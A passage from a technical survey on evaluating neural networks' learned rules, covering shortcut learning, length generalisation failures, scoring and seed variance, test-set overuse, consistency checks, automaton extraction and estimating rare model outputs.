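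Zhang and colleagues identified one feature that the trained model was using, the number of rules in the problem. Extra rules can only make more statements provable, so the answer to a problem with many rules is usually "true". In the rule-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues balanced the data to remove this relation for problems with up to 80 rules. The accuracy of the model trained on the original data fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced six-step problems. A model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on label-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original data.

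The number of facts and the average length of the rules also help predict the answer, and combinations of features predict it better than any one alone. To balance the answers for one combination of three such features, Zhang and colleagues would have had to generate at least 56 times as much data. Training on both kinds of problem did not fix this either. BERT then scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% on problems from a slightly changed version of the label-first generator.

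Sampling uniformly from all the problems would have been even worse for testing. More than 99.99% of them have the maximum number of possible statements and rules, so the sample would contain almost no small problems.

### Why training favours shortcuts

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang and colleagues explain the preference for shortcuts in terms of description length. Their idealised learner picks the shortest rule that fits the training data, so it will never choose the target rule if a shortcut also fits and has a shorter description.

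Suppose this learner has 10,000 random 50-letter strings, each labelled by whether it contains "aa". There is a 75% chance that all of them contain "aa". If they all do, the learner will choose "always yes", one of the simplest rules. The standard bound on its error still holds, because the rule is wrong on only 3 in 100,000 strings from the training distribution.

Sometimes even unlimited data from the same generator would not help. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model must decide whether two marked points in a graph lie exactly opposite each other on the same cycle. In every positive training example they do, and in every negative one they lie on separate cycles. The simpler rule of checking whether the points are connected therefore gives the right answer every time. It would also pass any test from that generator, since p is exactly zero.

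The amount of text a model can see affects which shortcuts are available. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions with arithmetic modulo 10, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), which equals 7. Chain-of-thought models wrote all their working in one growing text and could see all of it at every step, while recursive models saw only the current subproblem.

The right answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem, but a model that sees the full text can also use clues elsewhere in it, such as an earlier value that happened to equal the answer throughout training. Yang and colleagues prove that this can make the model fail even on subproblems from its training data. If the model's rule is shorter than every rule that fits the data using only the subproblem, then the model answers at least one subproblem correctly in the full text but incorrectly when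 it appears alone. Otherwise, the model's rule would also fit the data when shown only the subproblems, which would make it one of the rules it is supposed to be shorter than.

They then planted clues in the training data to see whether models would use them. In one case, a value from deep in the working always equalled the final answer. The chain-of-thought model scored 100% on new examples with this clue. When the clue no longer matched the answer, its accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. In another case, the clue was whether the answer appeared at an odd or even position in the text, and the model followed it 90.3% of the time. Across six such experiments, the chain-of-thought model scored at least 99.7% with the clue intact and at most 14.7% with it broken. The recursive model, which had no access to the clues, scored at least 86.0% when they were broken.

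Chain-of-thought accuracy also fell sharply when the working got longer:

| Length of working, relative to the training limit | Chain-of-thought model | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |

The planted clues show that these models will learn a shortcut if the data contain one, but not which rule caused the failures on longer working, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

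The theory is also only a rough guide to ordinary training, which doesn't search for the shortest description. Which of two rules is shorter can depend on the language used to describe them. An LSTM can naturally keep the last written bit because it updates a stored state at every symbol, while a transformer has to find that bit by comparing positions. This might be why the two networks learned different rules from the same flip-flop data, but nobody has measured the relevant description lengths.

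### State tracking and arithmetic in newer models

For some tasks, theory implies that a transformer with a good score must have learned a wrong rule. In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to keep track of five objects as they change places, and the best one scored above 99% at length 100. But if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can do this task at every length in a single pass. That transformer must then fail on some longer inputs, although the theory doesn't give their length.

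A transformer can avoid this limit by writing out enough intermediate steps, but current models differ widely in how well they do this. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gave ten models five documents, each describing 1,000 events in which rooms were swapped. Using reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents, while five others solved at most one. A perfect score on only five documents is consistent with an error rate of up to 45%, so the three best models may also fail often.

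*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track states, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. Models from the previous generation understood the task and got the first steps right, but often failed after a certain number of steps. A test that stopped before that point would have missed the difference between the two generations.

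The task remains difficult when it is presented as program code, a familiar format for language models. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on code that rearranged values and occasionally printed them. Transformers still failed, while linear recurrent networks capable of state tracking did well. Linear recurrent networks have a simplified update that makes training faster. They could do worse than ordinary recurrent networks when the code did not fully reveal each change, so their success also depended on how the test presented the task.

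*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* argues that understanding much real source code requires more state tracking than current language models can do. It also suggests that problems of intermediate difficulty, which researchers have studied less than the hardest ones, may be closer to the state tracking models need in practice.

Old failures on addition are weaker evidence about current models. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could add some pairs of eight-digit numbers but got 9991999919909993 + 6109199190990097 wrong. They picked such examples to show that errors existed, so their result doesn't show how often GPT-4 failed on random sums.

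### When rare errors are acceptable

A rule that is wrong only on very rare inputs may be good enough. Someone who needs to add random 100-digit numbers, and can accept 4 wrong answers in 10,000, has no practical reason to reject the five-column shortcut. A large enough random test can show that the error rate is acceptable without showing whether the model learned addition. But that error rate applies only if the inputs in use are also drawn at random from the test distribution.

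Ordinary use can easily break the first condition. Write one third and two thirds to 100 decimal places, rounding the last digit, and add them:

0.333…33 + 0.666…67 = 1.000…00

The last column starts a carry and every other column sums to 9, so the five-column shortcut always fails. Random 100-digit numbers practically never produce a carry this long, but a program that works with fractions could produce one every day. Even a small change in how problems are generated can affect a model's score. Zhang and colleagues' two generators were both reasonable ways to produce the same kind of problem, but a model that did well on one could do badly on the other.

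Rare errors also add up when a larger computation uses the rule many times. At an error rate of 0.06% per read, 1,000 independent reads have a 45% chance of including at least one error. The larger computation may also produce difficult inputs much more often than a random generator would.

How much harm each error does also matters, and that depends on how the answer is used. On 99…9 + 1, the shortcut's answer is too small by a million, which is negligible next to a number with 101 digits. An error of that size would be harmless in a rough estimate but could be disastrous in cryptography, where every digit has to be right.

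A low error rate on random inputs gives no protection when someone can choose the inputs. An attacker who finds one counterexample can use it every time. Users can also find counterexamples without meaning harm, because people testing whether a program can add often try sums like 999,999 + 1.

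## Scoring, random seeds and reuse of the test set

Even well-chosen long inputs can give a misleading score. The score also depends on how the tester marks each output, which training run produced the model, and whether anyone has already used the test to choose between versions of the model.

### Exact match and per-symbol accuracy

Exact match counts an output as correct only if every symbol is right, while per-symbol accuracy is the share of symbols that are right. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right 99% of the time, with independent errors. It gets all 11 digits of a short sum right in 90% of cases, but all 101 digits of a long one in only 36%. Exact match falls by more than half even though per-digit accuracy is unchanged. The tester has to compare the per-digit error rate at both lengths to find out whether individual digits get harder to predict.

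Per-symbol accuracy can make rare errors almost invisible. The addition shortcut that ignores carries from more than five columns away gets 99.96% of random 100-digit sums entirely right. It gets about 99.9995% of the individual digits right, which rounds to 100.00% at two decimal places.

Some evaluations also give the model the correct earlier symbols while it predicts the next one, a practice called teacher forcing. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* computes its scores this way. Suppose a model writes the answer to 99…9 + 1 from the front and misses the carry. Without teacher forcing, it would write a long row of nines. With teacher forcing, it gets the first digit wrong but is then given the correct 1, which reveals that the carry reached the front. It can then get the other digits right and score 99% on a 100-digit answer. A perfect score means the same thing with or without teacher forcing,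 because a model that makes no mistakes always has correct symbols before it. Any imperfect score may be much higher than the model would get without teacher forcing.

Averaging over positions can also hide a failure. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained recurrent networks to keep a running total modulo 5 of up to 40 numbers. They tested the networks on longer sequences and scored only the last position. A network that was perfect for the first 40 numbers and then guessed would score 20% at position 80, but 60% averaged over all 80 positions.

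### Outputs that stop too early

A model that generates its answer one token at a time usually finishes by producing a special end symbol. In training, that symbol never comes after the end of the longest output, so the model may learn to stop by about that point, whatever the input.

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the failure on long outputs comes from the model's decision about when to stop. They used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a model must translate into actions. For example, "walk left twice" becomes "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". They trained models on outputs up to a chosen length and tested them on longer ones, up to 48 actions.

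They scored ordinary models by exact match, then blocked the end symbol and cut the output at the correct length. They also trained models without any end symbol and scored those with the correct length supplied. These are the transformer's results, each the median of five runs:

| Training cut-off, in actions | Ordinary exact match | End symbol blocked, correct length supplied | Trained without an end symbol, correct length supplied |
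|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| 26 | 0% | 76% | 82% |
| 33 | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| 40 | 0% | 97% | 100% |

With a cut-off of 40, a tester who looked only at ordinary exact match would conclude that the transformer had learned nothing useful about longer outputs. But 97% is too generous a score for the whole task, because stopping at the right point is part of following a command. "Twice" and "thrice", for example, differ only in how often the action repeats.

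At a cut-off of 22, about 80% of the test commands contain a pattern, such as "walk around left thrice", that never occurs in the training data, so length alone does not explain the low scores.

Learning to stop can also damage the rest of the output. In a bracket-matching task, Newman and colleagues tested recurrent networks on strings ten times as long as those in training. Their score measured how reliably the network favoured the right closing bracket, so it did not depend on stopping. Networks trained with an end symbol scored 60% to 68%, and those trained without one scored 86% to 98%. The internal states of the networks trained with an end symbol depended more on position in the string, and became disordered beyond the training length. But in German-to-English translation, removing the end symbol made no consistent difference, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain other clues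 to their length.

For transformers, how the network represents position seems to cause much of the stopping problem. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, repeated the SCAN experiment with encodings of the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. With the end symbol in use and no help with output length, the median exact match rose from 0% to 100% at cut-offs of 33, 36 and 40. At a cut-off of 22, it reached only 20%.

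In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) looked more closely at the wrong outputs. They trained small transformers to copy a string of a's and b's, flip every letter, or reverse the string. In one version, all training strings had 31 to 40 letters, and exact match collapsed as soon as strings were longer than 40. They therefore recorded separately whether each output was too short, too long, or wrong at positions that both it and the correct answer had.

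For copying and flipping, the outputs were mostly correct until they broke off near the training limit, but for reversal even the part before the break was wrong. Zavoral and colleagues suggest that the copying and flipping networks may have learned a general rule, which might appear if someone forced them to continue. They did not try this, and a correct beginning is weak evidence for such a rule. A network that copies the first 40 letters of a 60-letter string and stops has produced nothing at the lengths in question. Newman and colleagues did force their models to continue, and those trained with an end symbol often repeated the last action or added irrelevant ones.

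The reversal result may have a separate explanation, because the networks for that task had one layer and earlier theoretical work indicates that reversal needs two.

### Was it the stop, the positions or the rule?

A tester can separate the likely causes by rerunning the model twice with the end symbol blocked and the correct length supplied. The first rerun uses the same long inputs. The second uses short inputs moved to late positions, for example by numbering the first token 400 instead of 1. If the network encodes only distances between tokens, renumbering changes nothing, so the tester has to put neutral filler between the parts of the input instead.

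| Cause of the failure | Long input | Short input at late positions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong stop | Correct | Correct |
| Positions never seen in training | Usually wrong | Wrong |
| Rule that works only on short inputs | Wrong | Correct |

The causes can overlap. In the SCAN experiments, the position encoding helped cause the wrong stops, and training with an end symbol also made the content of the outputs worse.

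Zavoral and colleagues ran a variant that helps to separate the effects of stopping and position. They padded every training output to 70 symbols with a c followed by d's, so the networks learned to produce symbols at all 70 output positions and the true end always came at the same place. On longer strings, the networks still switched from letters to padding too early. Neither the end symbol nor unfamiliar output positions can therefore fully explain the error, though in training the networks had produced only padding at the late positions.

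Training can also cover the late positions, as in the automata experiments with shifted position numbers. Some failures remained in those experiments, and Liu and colleagues saw similar results when they removed position encodings, so unfamiliar position numbers were not the only problem.

### Fifty networks with the same settings

The flip-flop transformers' error rates varied widely with the random seed, and similar differences can appear on long inputs. The seed is a number that determines the network's random initial parameters and usually the order of its training examples.

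Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 recurrent networks that differed only in their random seeds. Each input was a string of symbols from an alphabet of 40, and the network had to replace each symbol with three symbols from a group assigned to it. The 100,000 training inputs each had 5 to 10 symbols, with none repeated within an input. Each test set had 2,000 strings.

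| Test inputs | Lowest of 50 | Mean | Highest of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 symbols, no repeats | 99.73% | 99.85% | 99.88% |
| 5 to 10 symbols, with repeats | 45.70% | 86.67% | 99.85% |
| 1 to 4 symbols | 32.80% | 64.36% | 96.35% |
| 11 to 15 symbols | 0.15% | 32.09% | 97.60% |

The ordinary test did not reveal these differences. Of the 50 networks, the one that did best on long strings did worst on strings with repeated symbols, and the two scores had a correlation of −0.71 across all the networks. Performance on one kind of unfamiliar input would therefore have been a poor guide to performance on the other.

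Transformers vary in the same way. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 25 million parameters on 30 million additions of numbers with up to 40 digits. They wrote each number with its units digit first and put the same letter before digits in the same column, so 42 + 39 = 81 became a2b4 + a9b3 = a1b8, leaving out the zeros added as padding. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of sums right at every length up to 100 digits, tested on 1,000 sums per length. All ten runs were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely.

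To find the source of the variation, Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of initial parameters with five orders of the training data. Results differed greatly between data orders even with the same initial parameters, although some sets of initial parameters did well with every order. Making the network ten times larger did not noticeably reduce the variation.

The scoring rule probably exaggerates some of these differences. If we leave out two runs that failed almost completely, over 90% of the wrong 100-digit answers had just one wrong digit. A run that got only half its sums right could therefore have had well over 99% of its digits right.

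But exact-match scoring does not fully explain the divide between good and bad runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with hundreds of different seeds on additions of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit additions. At many network sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that generalised and one that did not. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the network's largest loss on any token of the answer. When runs form two clusters, the average score can fall between them, at a value that almost no single run gets.

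The same thing happens in small language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten initialisations of each size. Some abilities appeared suddenly, at random points in training, when the network learned an attention pattern they depend on.

### One trained model or a training method

Someone who wants to use one particular network can ignore the other seeds. Picking the highest of 50 scores on 2,000 test strings would inflate a score near 97.6% by only about a percentage point, so Weber and colleagues' best network really was good at long strings of the kind tested.

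A claim about a training method covers future training runs, so the sample size is the number of runs. Ten networks tested on 1,000 sums each give ten observations of the method, not 10,000. If all ten runs succeed, the bound for random samples with no failures still allows a failure rate of up to 26% in future runs. With five successful runs out of five the figure is 45%, and with three out of three it is 63%.

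Comparing two methods also takes many runs. Weber and colleagues' scores on long strings had a standard deviation of 20.6 percentage points. With that much variation and five runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 13 points, so an apparent improvement of 20 points could easily be due to chance.

A method can also change how much scores vary between training runs without changing the average much. Goo and colleagues trained seven ordinary recurrent networks and seven with an added attention mechanism in the top layer. At length 80, the ordinary networks scored between 33% and 87%, with a mean of 69%. The networks with attention scored between 62% and 80%, with a mean of 71%. The attention design is safer for someone who can train only one network, but a single run of each could have made either design look much better.

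### When the long test guides development

Suppose a researcher compares 20 models on the same 200 test items, and every model has a true accuracy of 90%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model scores about 94%. On 200 new items it would score about 90%. If the models are 20 checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run, they tend to fail on the same items, and the gap is smaller.

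More test items reduce this kind of luck. With 2,000 items, the winner would score only about 91.3%. But a larger test doesn't help if the models really differ at the lengths tested. A researcher who keeps whichever checkpoint, position encoding or data format does best at 100 digits has used those sums to develop the method. Even though the network never trained on sums of that length, its score on them no longer estimates how the method would do at a length nobody had looked at.

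Zhou and colleagues' work shows how this can happen in a careful study. They presented the best of ten runs and chose the learning rate partly by accuracy at 100 digits. Their format also had 102 column labels, and all of them appeared in training, though no single training sum used more than about 40. That is just enough for a 100-digit sum, whose answer can have 101 digits, but longer sums soon run out of labels. The results show that a transformer can learn to add 100-digit numbers from shorter examples, but they are much weaker evidence about 150 digits or about what an ordinary run would achieve.

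They also report that training on longer inputs increased the range disproportionately. Models trained on up to 20 digits worked up to 25, those trained on up to 30 worked up to 45, and those trained on up to 40 worked up to 100. Each result comes from the best of five runs, so the typical run may not follow this pattern.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes widespread tuning of this kind on VQA-CP, a test of answering questions about images. The test's designers made the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test, so that a model could not succeed by repeating the usual answer. But they provided no separate development set, and for almost all the published methods, researchers used the test set to choose between models.

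Answer frequencies in the test set were roughly the reverse of those in training, so a model could score well by giving answers that had been rare in training. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the image and picked answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training for questions with the same first words. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on questions about numbers, while the best published methods in their comparison scored 73% and 31%. On questions held out from the training data, the program's scores fell to 55% and 11%.

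Teney and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Length tests carry the same risk because developers often know exactly how the test inputs differ from the training inputs and can build a method around that difference. Shortcuts can arise without such tuning, but tuning selects for the ones that raise the test score.

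### Choosing a checkpoint without the long test

The alternative is to choose models by their scores on inputs of the training lengths, but these scores may not show which models generalise better. Csordás and colleagues found this with COGS, a task of translating English sentences into logical formulas, whose test includes unfamiliar combinations and deeper structures. The original researchers stopped training when the score on ordinary validation data stopped improving, and reported 35% accuracy on the hard test. When Csordás and colleagues turned off this early stopping in the original code, accuracy rose to 65%, and with other changes it reached 81%. The models' scores on ordinary data were all close to 100%.

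Accuracy on long inputs can also fluctuate within a single training run. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained jointly on an addition task at lengths up to 16 and related tasks at lengths up to 32. Accuracy on the addition task was stable up to length 16 but fluctuated strongly from 17 to 32. If someone picks the checkpoint with the highest long-input score, the next checkpoint might be much worse.

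Two papers from 2026 avoid this by fixing in advance how they choose a checkpoint. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* uses the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the training lengths, without considering the test results. Goo and colleagues report the last checkpoint of every run, then check the results using the checkpoint with the lowest loss at length 40. Switching to that checkpoint could change which design did best on average. A rule fixed in advance makes the test fair, but it may select a checkpoint that generalises worse than another from the same run.

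### Remedies and their costs

A researcher can reserve some lengths for a final test. For example, one who trains on up to 40 digits could use 41 to 60 to make every choice, then test once on 80 to 100. Csordás and colleagues recommend this kind of split, with a test set harder than the one used for development. They also recommend making choices by accuracy rather than loss, because loss can rise on hard inputs even as accuracy improves.

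The drawback is that lengths 41 to 60 no longer count as unseen, and the best model at 60 may not be the best at 100. In Goo and colleagues' tests, a design with longer-range attention in the top layer had the highest average at length 80, with 75% against 69% for the ordinary networks. At length 160 it scored 30% against their 33%, though both gaps are small compared with the variation between seeds. If the final test goes badly and the researcher changes the method, the held-back lengths no longer count as unseen either. The researcher can always generate longer sums for addition, but long natural documents are scarce.

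Testing on fresh items from the same generator removes any advantage a method had from being lucky on the old ones. For addition or parity, fresh items take almost no effort to generate. But they don't correct for tuning a method to the generator itself. To address that, someone outside the project could write a different generator, for example one that produces long carries. This takes more work, and the new scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

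If no fresh items are available, the researcher can lower the bound to allow for the number of models compared. In the example with 20 models, an ordinary 95% bound on the winner's 94% score would wrongly put its accuracy above 90%. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by 20 lowers the bound to about 88%. This works only if the researcher has counted every model tried, including abandoned ones.

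Reporting all seeds takes the most computing, because ten runs need ten times as much as one. Plotting every run is better than giving an average, which would hide a split into two clusters. Comparisons should use the same seeds for every method. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) adopted this rule, and another against tuning the seeds, after ten runs of one method on COGS scored anywhere from 54% to 73%. Repeating the training of a large language model is usually impractical, so the tester can make claims only about that model, not about the method that produced it.

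## Searching for failures and inspecting the learned rule

A tester who suspects a particular weakness can test for it directly instead of relying on random sampling. Using only the model's inputs and outputs, the tester can generate more of the relevant rare inputs or check whether the model's answers are consistent with one another. If the tester can also read the network's internal values, they can search for failures more systematically or try to work out which rule the network has learned.

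### Generating more of the rare inputs

An addition model that ignores carries from more than ten columns away would get about 4 in a billion random 100-digit sums wrong. A tester would need to try about 740 million random sums of that length for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Building long carries into the test sums is much quicker. The tester picks one of the 90 places where such a carry fits, chooses digits there so that one column starts a carry and the next ten each add up to 9, and fills in the other columns at random. This model fails on the first sum built this way.

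The tester can convert the failure rate on these sums into an error rate on random ones by multiplying it by the share of random sums that contain one of these carries, about 4.05 in a billion. If another model fails on 200 of 1,000 constructed sums, for example, the carries cause about 0.2 × 4.05, or 0.8, errors per billion random sums. A tester would need about 3.7 billion random sums for a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors.

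The general method is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of an input under the test distribution and q(x) its probability under the tester's generator. Each failure gets the weight p(x)/q(x), each success counts as zero, and the average estimates the error rate. In the example, the weight is 4.05 billionths for nearly every sum. A sum with two of these carries gets half that weight, because the generator is twice as likely to produce it.

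The estimate is correct on average only if the generator can produce every input on which the model fails. If a model passes all 1,000 constructed sums, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of the sums with these carries. That result gives no information about sums without them, so the tester also needs an ordinary random sample.

Reweighting can also give badly wrong estimates if the two distributions are too different. Suppose a tester draws 100-bit strings in which each bit is a 1 with probability 0.9, then reweights the failures to estimate the error rate on fair coin flips. A string with 90 ones gets a weight of about 10<sup>−16</sup>. Nearly all the weight belongs to strings with about 50 ones, which this generator practically never produces. A model that guesses has a true error rate of 50%, but 1,000 strings from this generator would usually give an estimate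 below one in a million. Drawing half the tests from the ordinary distribution prevents this, because no weight can then exceed 2.

### Checking answers against one another

Sometimes a tester has no answer key for long inputs but knows how the answers to different inputs should be related. In the flip-flop task, for example, deleting an ignore instruction must not change the final answer. A model that remembers only 64 instructions will often break this rule when the tester deletes a long run of ignores.

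If two answers break a consistency rule such as a + b = b + a, at least one of them is wrong, but answers that satisfy the rule can still be wrong. An addition shortcut that ignores distant carries treats the two numbers alike, so swapping them never exposes the error. Comparing its answers to 99…9 + 1 and 100…0 + 0, which should be equal, does expose it.

For some tasks, checks of this kind are enough to bound the average error. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) developed the idea in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*. Parity is a simple example. For two strings x and y of the same length, let x ⊕ y be the string with a 1 wherever exactly one of them has a 1. The parity of x ⊕ y is the sum of the parities of x and y, modulo 2. The tester draws x and y at random, runs the model on x, y and x ⊕ y, and checks that the three answers satisfy this relation.

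A model that always answers "even" passes every time. So does any model that reports whether a fixed set of positions in the string contains an odd number of ones. Conversely, a model that passes with probability 1 − δ agrees with one of these rules on at least a fraction 1 − δ of all strings.

To prove this, for each of the 2<sup>n</sup> rules, let c be the share of strings on which the model agrees with the rule, minus the share on which it disagrees. The probability of passing is ½ + ½Σc³. The squares of the c values add up to 1, so Σc³ is at most the largest c, c<sub>max</sub>. The probability of passing is therefore at most ½ + ½c<sub>max</sub>, which is the share of strings on which the model agrees with the closest rule.

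The tester now has to show that the closest rule uses every position. Flipping any one bit should change the answer, so the tester runs one near-miss pair for each position. If the closest rule left out a position, flipping that bit would almost never change the model's answer. If 3,000 triples and 500 flips on 500-bit strings all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the model gets at least 99.9% of strings right, without having worked out the parity of any of them.

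Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also showed how to correct the remaining errors. To classify a difficult string x, the tester draws a random string r and adds the model's answers for r and x ⊕ r. Both strings are uniformly random, whatever x is. If the model's average error is 0.1%, the combined answer is right with probability at least 99.8%, even if the model always fails on x itself. Repeating this with several random choices of r and taking the majority answer makes an error even less likely. Few tasks have the structure this requires, and the result applies to the model together with the correction procedure.

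Splitting an input connects long strings to short ones. The parity of a string is the sum of the parities of its two halves, modulo 2. If the model's error rate at length L is e(L), and the answers for a random string and its halves fail to fit with probability δ, then

e(2L) ≤ 2e(L) + δ.

A tester who has checked all 65,536 strings of 16 bits can reach 512 bits by doubling the length five times. If δ is the same at each doubling, the error rate at 512 bits is at most 31δ. The same idea works for tasks without a formal rule. For example, a model's count of how often a document mentions a name should equal the sum of its counts for the separate pages, though the totals will also match if the model misses the same mentions both times.

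### Extracting an automaton to find counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues use a recurrent network's internal state to search for failures. They build a finite automaton that imitates the network and look for strings on which the two disagree.

The automaton comes from L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* chooses strings and runs the network on them to get their classifications. It treats two strings as leading to the same state if the network's classifications match when each ending tried so far is added to both. Once it has determined where each symbol leads from each state, it proposes the smallest automaton that fits the classifications. It then needs a check of whether this automaton matches the network on all strings, which must return a counterexample if it doesn't. A counterexample supplies a new ending, which separates states that L* had wrongly merged.

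Finding that counterexample is the hard part. The W-method would need a limit on the network's number of states, and random strings can take a very long time if the automaton is nearly right. Weiss and colleagues instead build a second, rougher automaton from the network's internal states:

1. Treat all possible internal states as one region.
2. Starting from the empty string, extend strings one symbol at a time. Record the region each string leads to in the network and the state it leads to in the L* automaton.
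3. If the network and the L* automaton classify a string differently, return it as a counterexample.
4. If two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the L* automaton, find an ending after which that automaton would classify them differently. Run both extended strings through the network.
5. If the network disagrees with the L* automaton on either, return that string. Otherwise the network itself treats the two strings differently, so the region is too coarse. Split it and start again.

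The first split is deliberately large, dividing the region along the ten numbers that differ most between the conflicting states. Each later split adds one region. The method always checks a counterexample on the network before returning it, so every counterexample it returns is a real disagreement between the network and the automaton. The tester still has to compare each one with the target rule, because the automaton may be wrong rather than the network.

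Weiss and colleagues tried this on a network that recognised simple email addresses and had classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. The search found its first counterexample in 2.9 seconds and its second, "25.net", in another 1.6 seconds. The network accepted "25.net" although it has no @ sign. It also misclassified "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", so three of the seven counterexamples found in total were mistakes by the network.

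Random sampling found no counterexamples in 400 seconds, apart from one that both methods were given at the start. But uniformly random strings are a weak baseline. Only about one in 2.3 million random six-character strings consists of two letters or digits followed by ".net", so random sampling would rarely find a string of that form even if the network accepted all of them. Deleting the @ from valid addresses might have exposed the problem just as quickly. However, the ordinary test set contained about 1,000 invalid strings made by randomly altering valid addresses, and the network rejected all of them.

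The method also did better than random sampling on strings of letters and balanced brackets. In 400 seconds, it found ten counterexamples for one network, while random sampling found two. Each of the early counterexamples extended the automaton by one level of nesting, until it could handle eight levels. With random sampling, it could handle two. The method's ninth counterexample was a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted, even though the network had scored perfectly on more than 44,000 training strings.

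In a third case, the network again had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the exact target rule, which required the digits 1 to 5 to appear in order among other letters. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the network had learned the rule. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

All these mistakes are on strings no longer than those in training, so they are not themselves failures of length generalisation. But they show that the networks had learned wrong rules, which is a reason to distrust them on longer strings.

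An extracted automaton can support a claim about longer strings because it classifies strings of any length. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on random ten-state rules, using strings of up to 26 symbols. The automata they extracted from one type of recurrent network, with up to 500 units in each of two layers, agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random 1,000-symbol strings. This is good evidence of how these networks behave on typical strings of that length, but it comes from a random sample. The method does not guarantee that the automaton and the network agree on every string, even when the search ends by itself. In one of 54 experiments, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. The method also relies on a state of fixed size, which transformers don't have.

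### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling needs a generator that makes failures common, but the tester may not know what causes them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used the network itself to find such a generator. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on short random inputs generated in eight ways, such as Python code ending in a colon. For each combination of model and input type, they chose up to 256 output tokens and tried to estimate how often each would be the model's top choice.

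The researchers already knew how often each model output the tokens being tested, because they had run it on about 4.3 billion inputs. These tokens appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. The estimation methods could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the rare token. One raises the probability of input tokens that, on average, push the model towards producing it. The other takes a random walk, replacing one input token at a time and favouring changes that raise the rare token's score. Both then reweight the results.

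A third method estimates how often the network produces the rare token without having to find an input that triggers it. It records the network's activations (its internal numbers) just before the output on 65,536 random inputs, and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and counts how many would produce the rare token. This assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. With many more samples the estimates improved, but then levelled off at a lower accuracy than the search methods reached, so the assumption must be at least partly wrong.

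On the four-layer model, the random walk was the most accurate method, with a typical error of a factor of about 5, compared with 7 or 8 for the other search method, 9 for the recombined activations, and 14 for guessing the same probability for every token. These factors are calculated from the average squared error of the logarithm. If the estimate is one in 100 million, the true probability might therefore be anywhere from one in 20 million to one in 500 million, and some individual errors were much larger.

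Even these figures are too favourable, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which someone testing a new model would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so an estimate of zero may mean only that the search failed. Recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

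Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with many sets of activations and keeps those that bring the rare token closest to being the top choice. It then copies the survivors with slight changes, raises the threshold, and repeats. If a tenth survive each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 0.1<sup>9</sup>, or one in a billion. The changes follow a distribution fitted to real activations, so a poor fit makes the estimate wrong.

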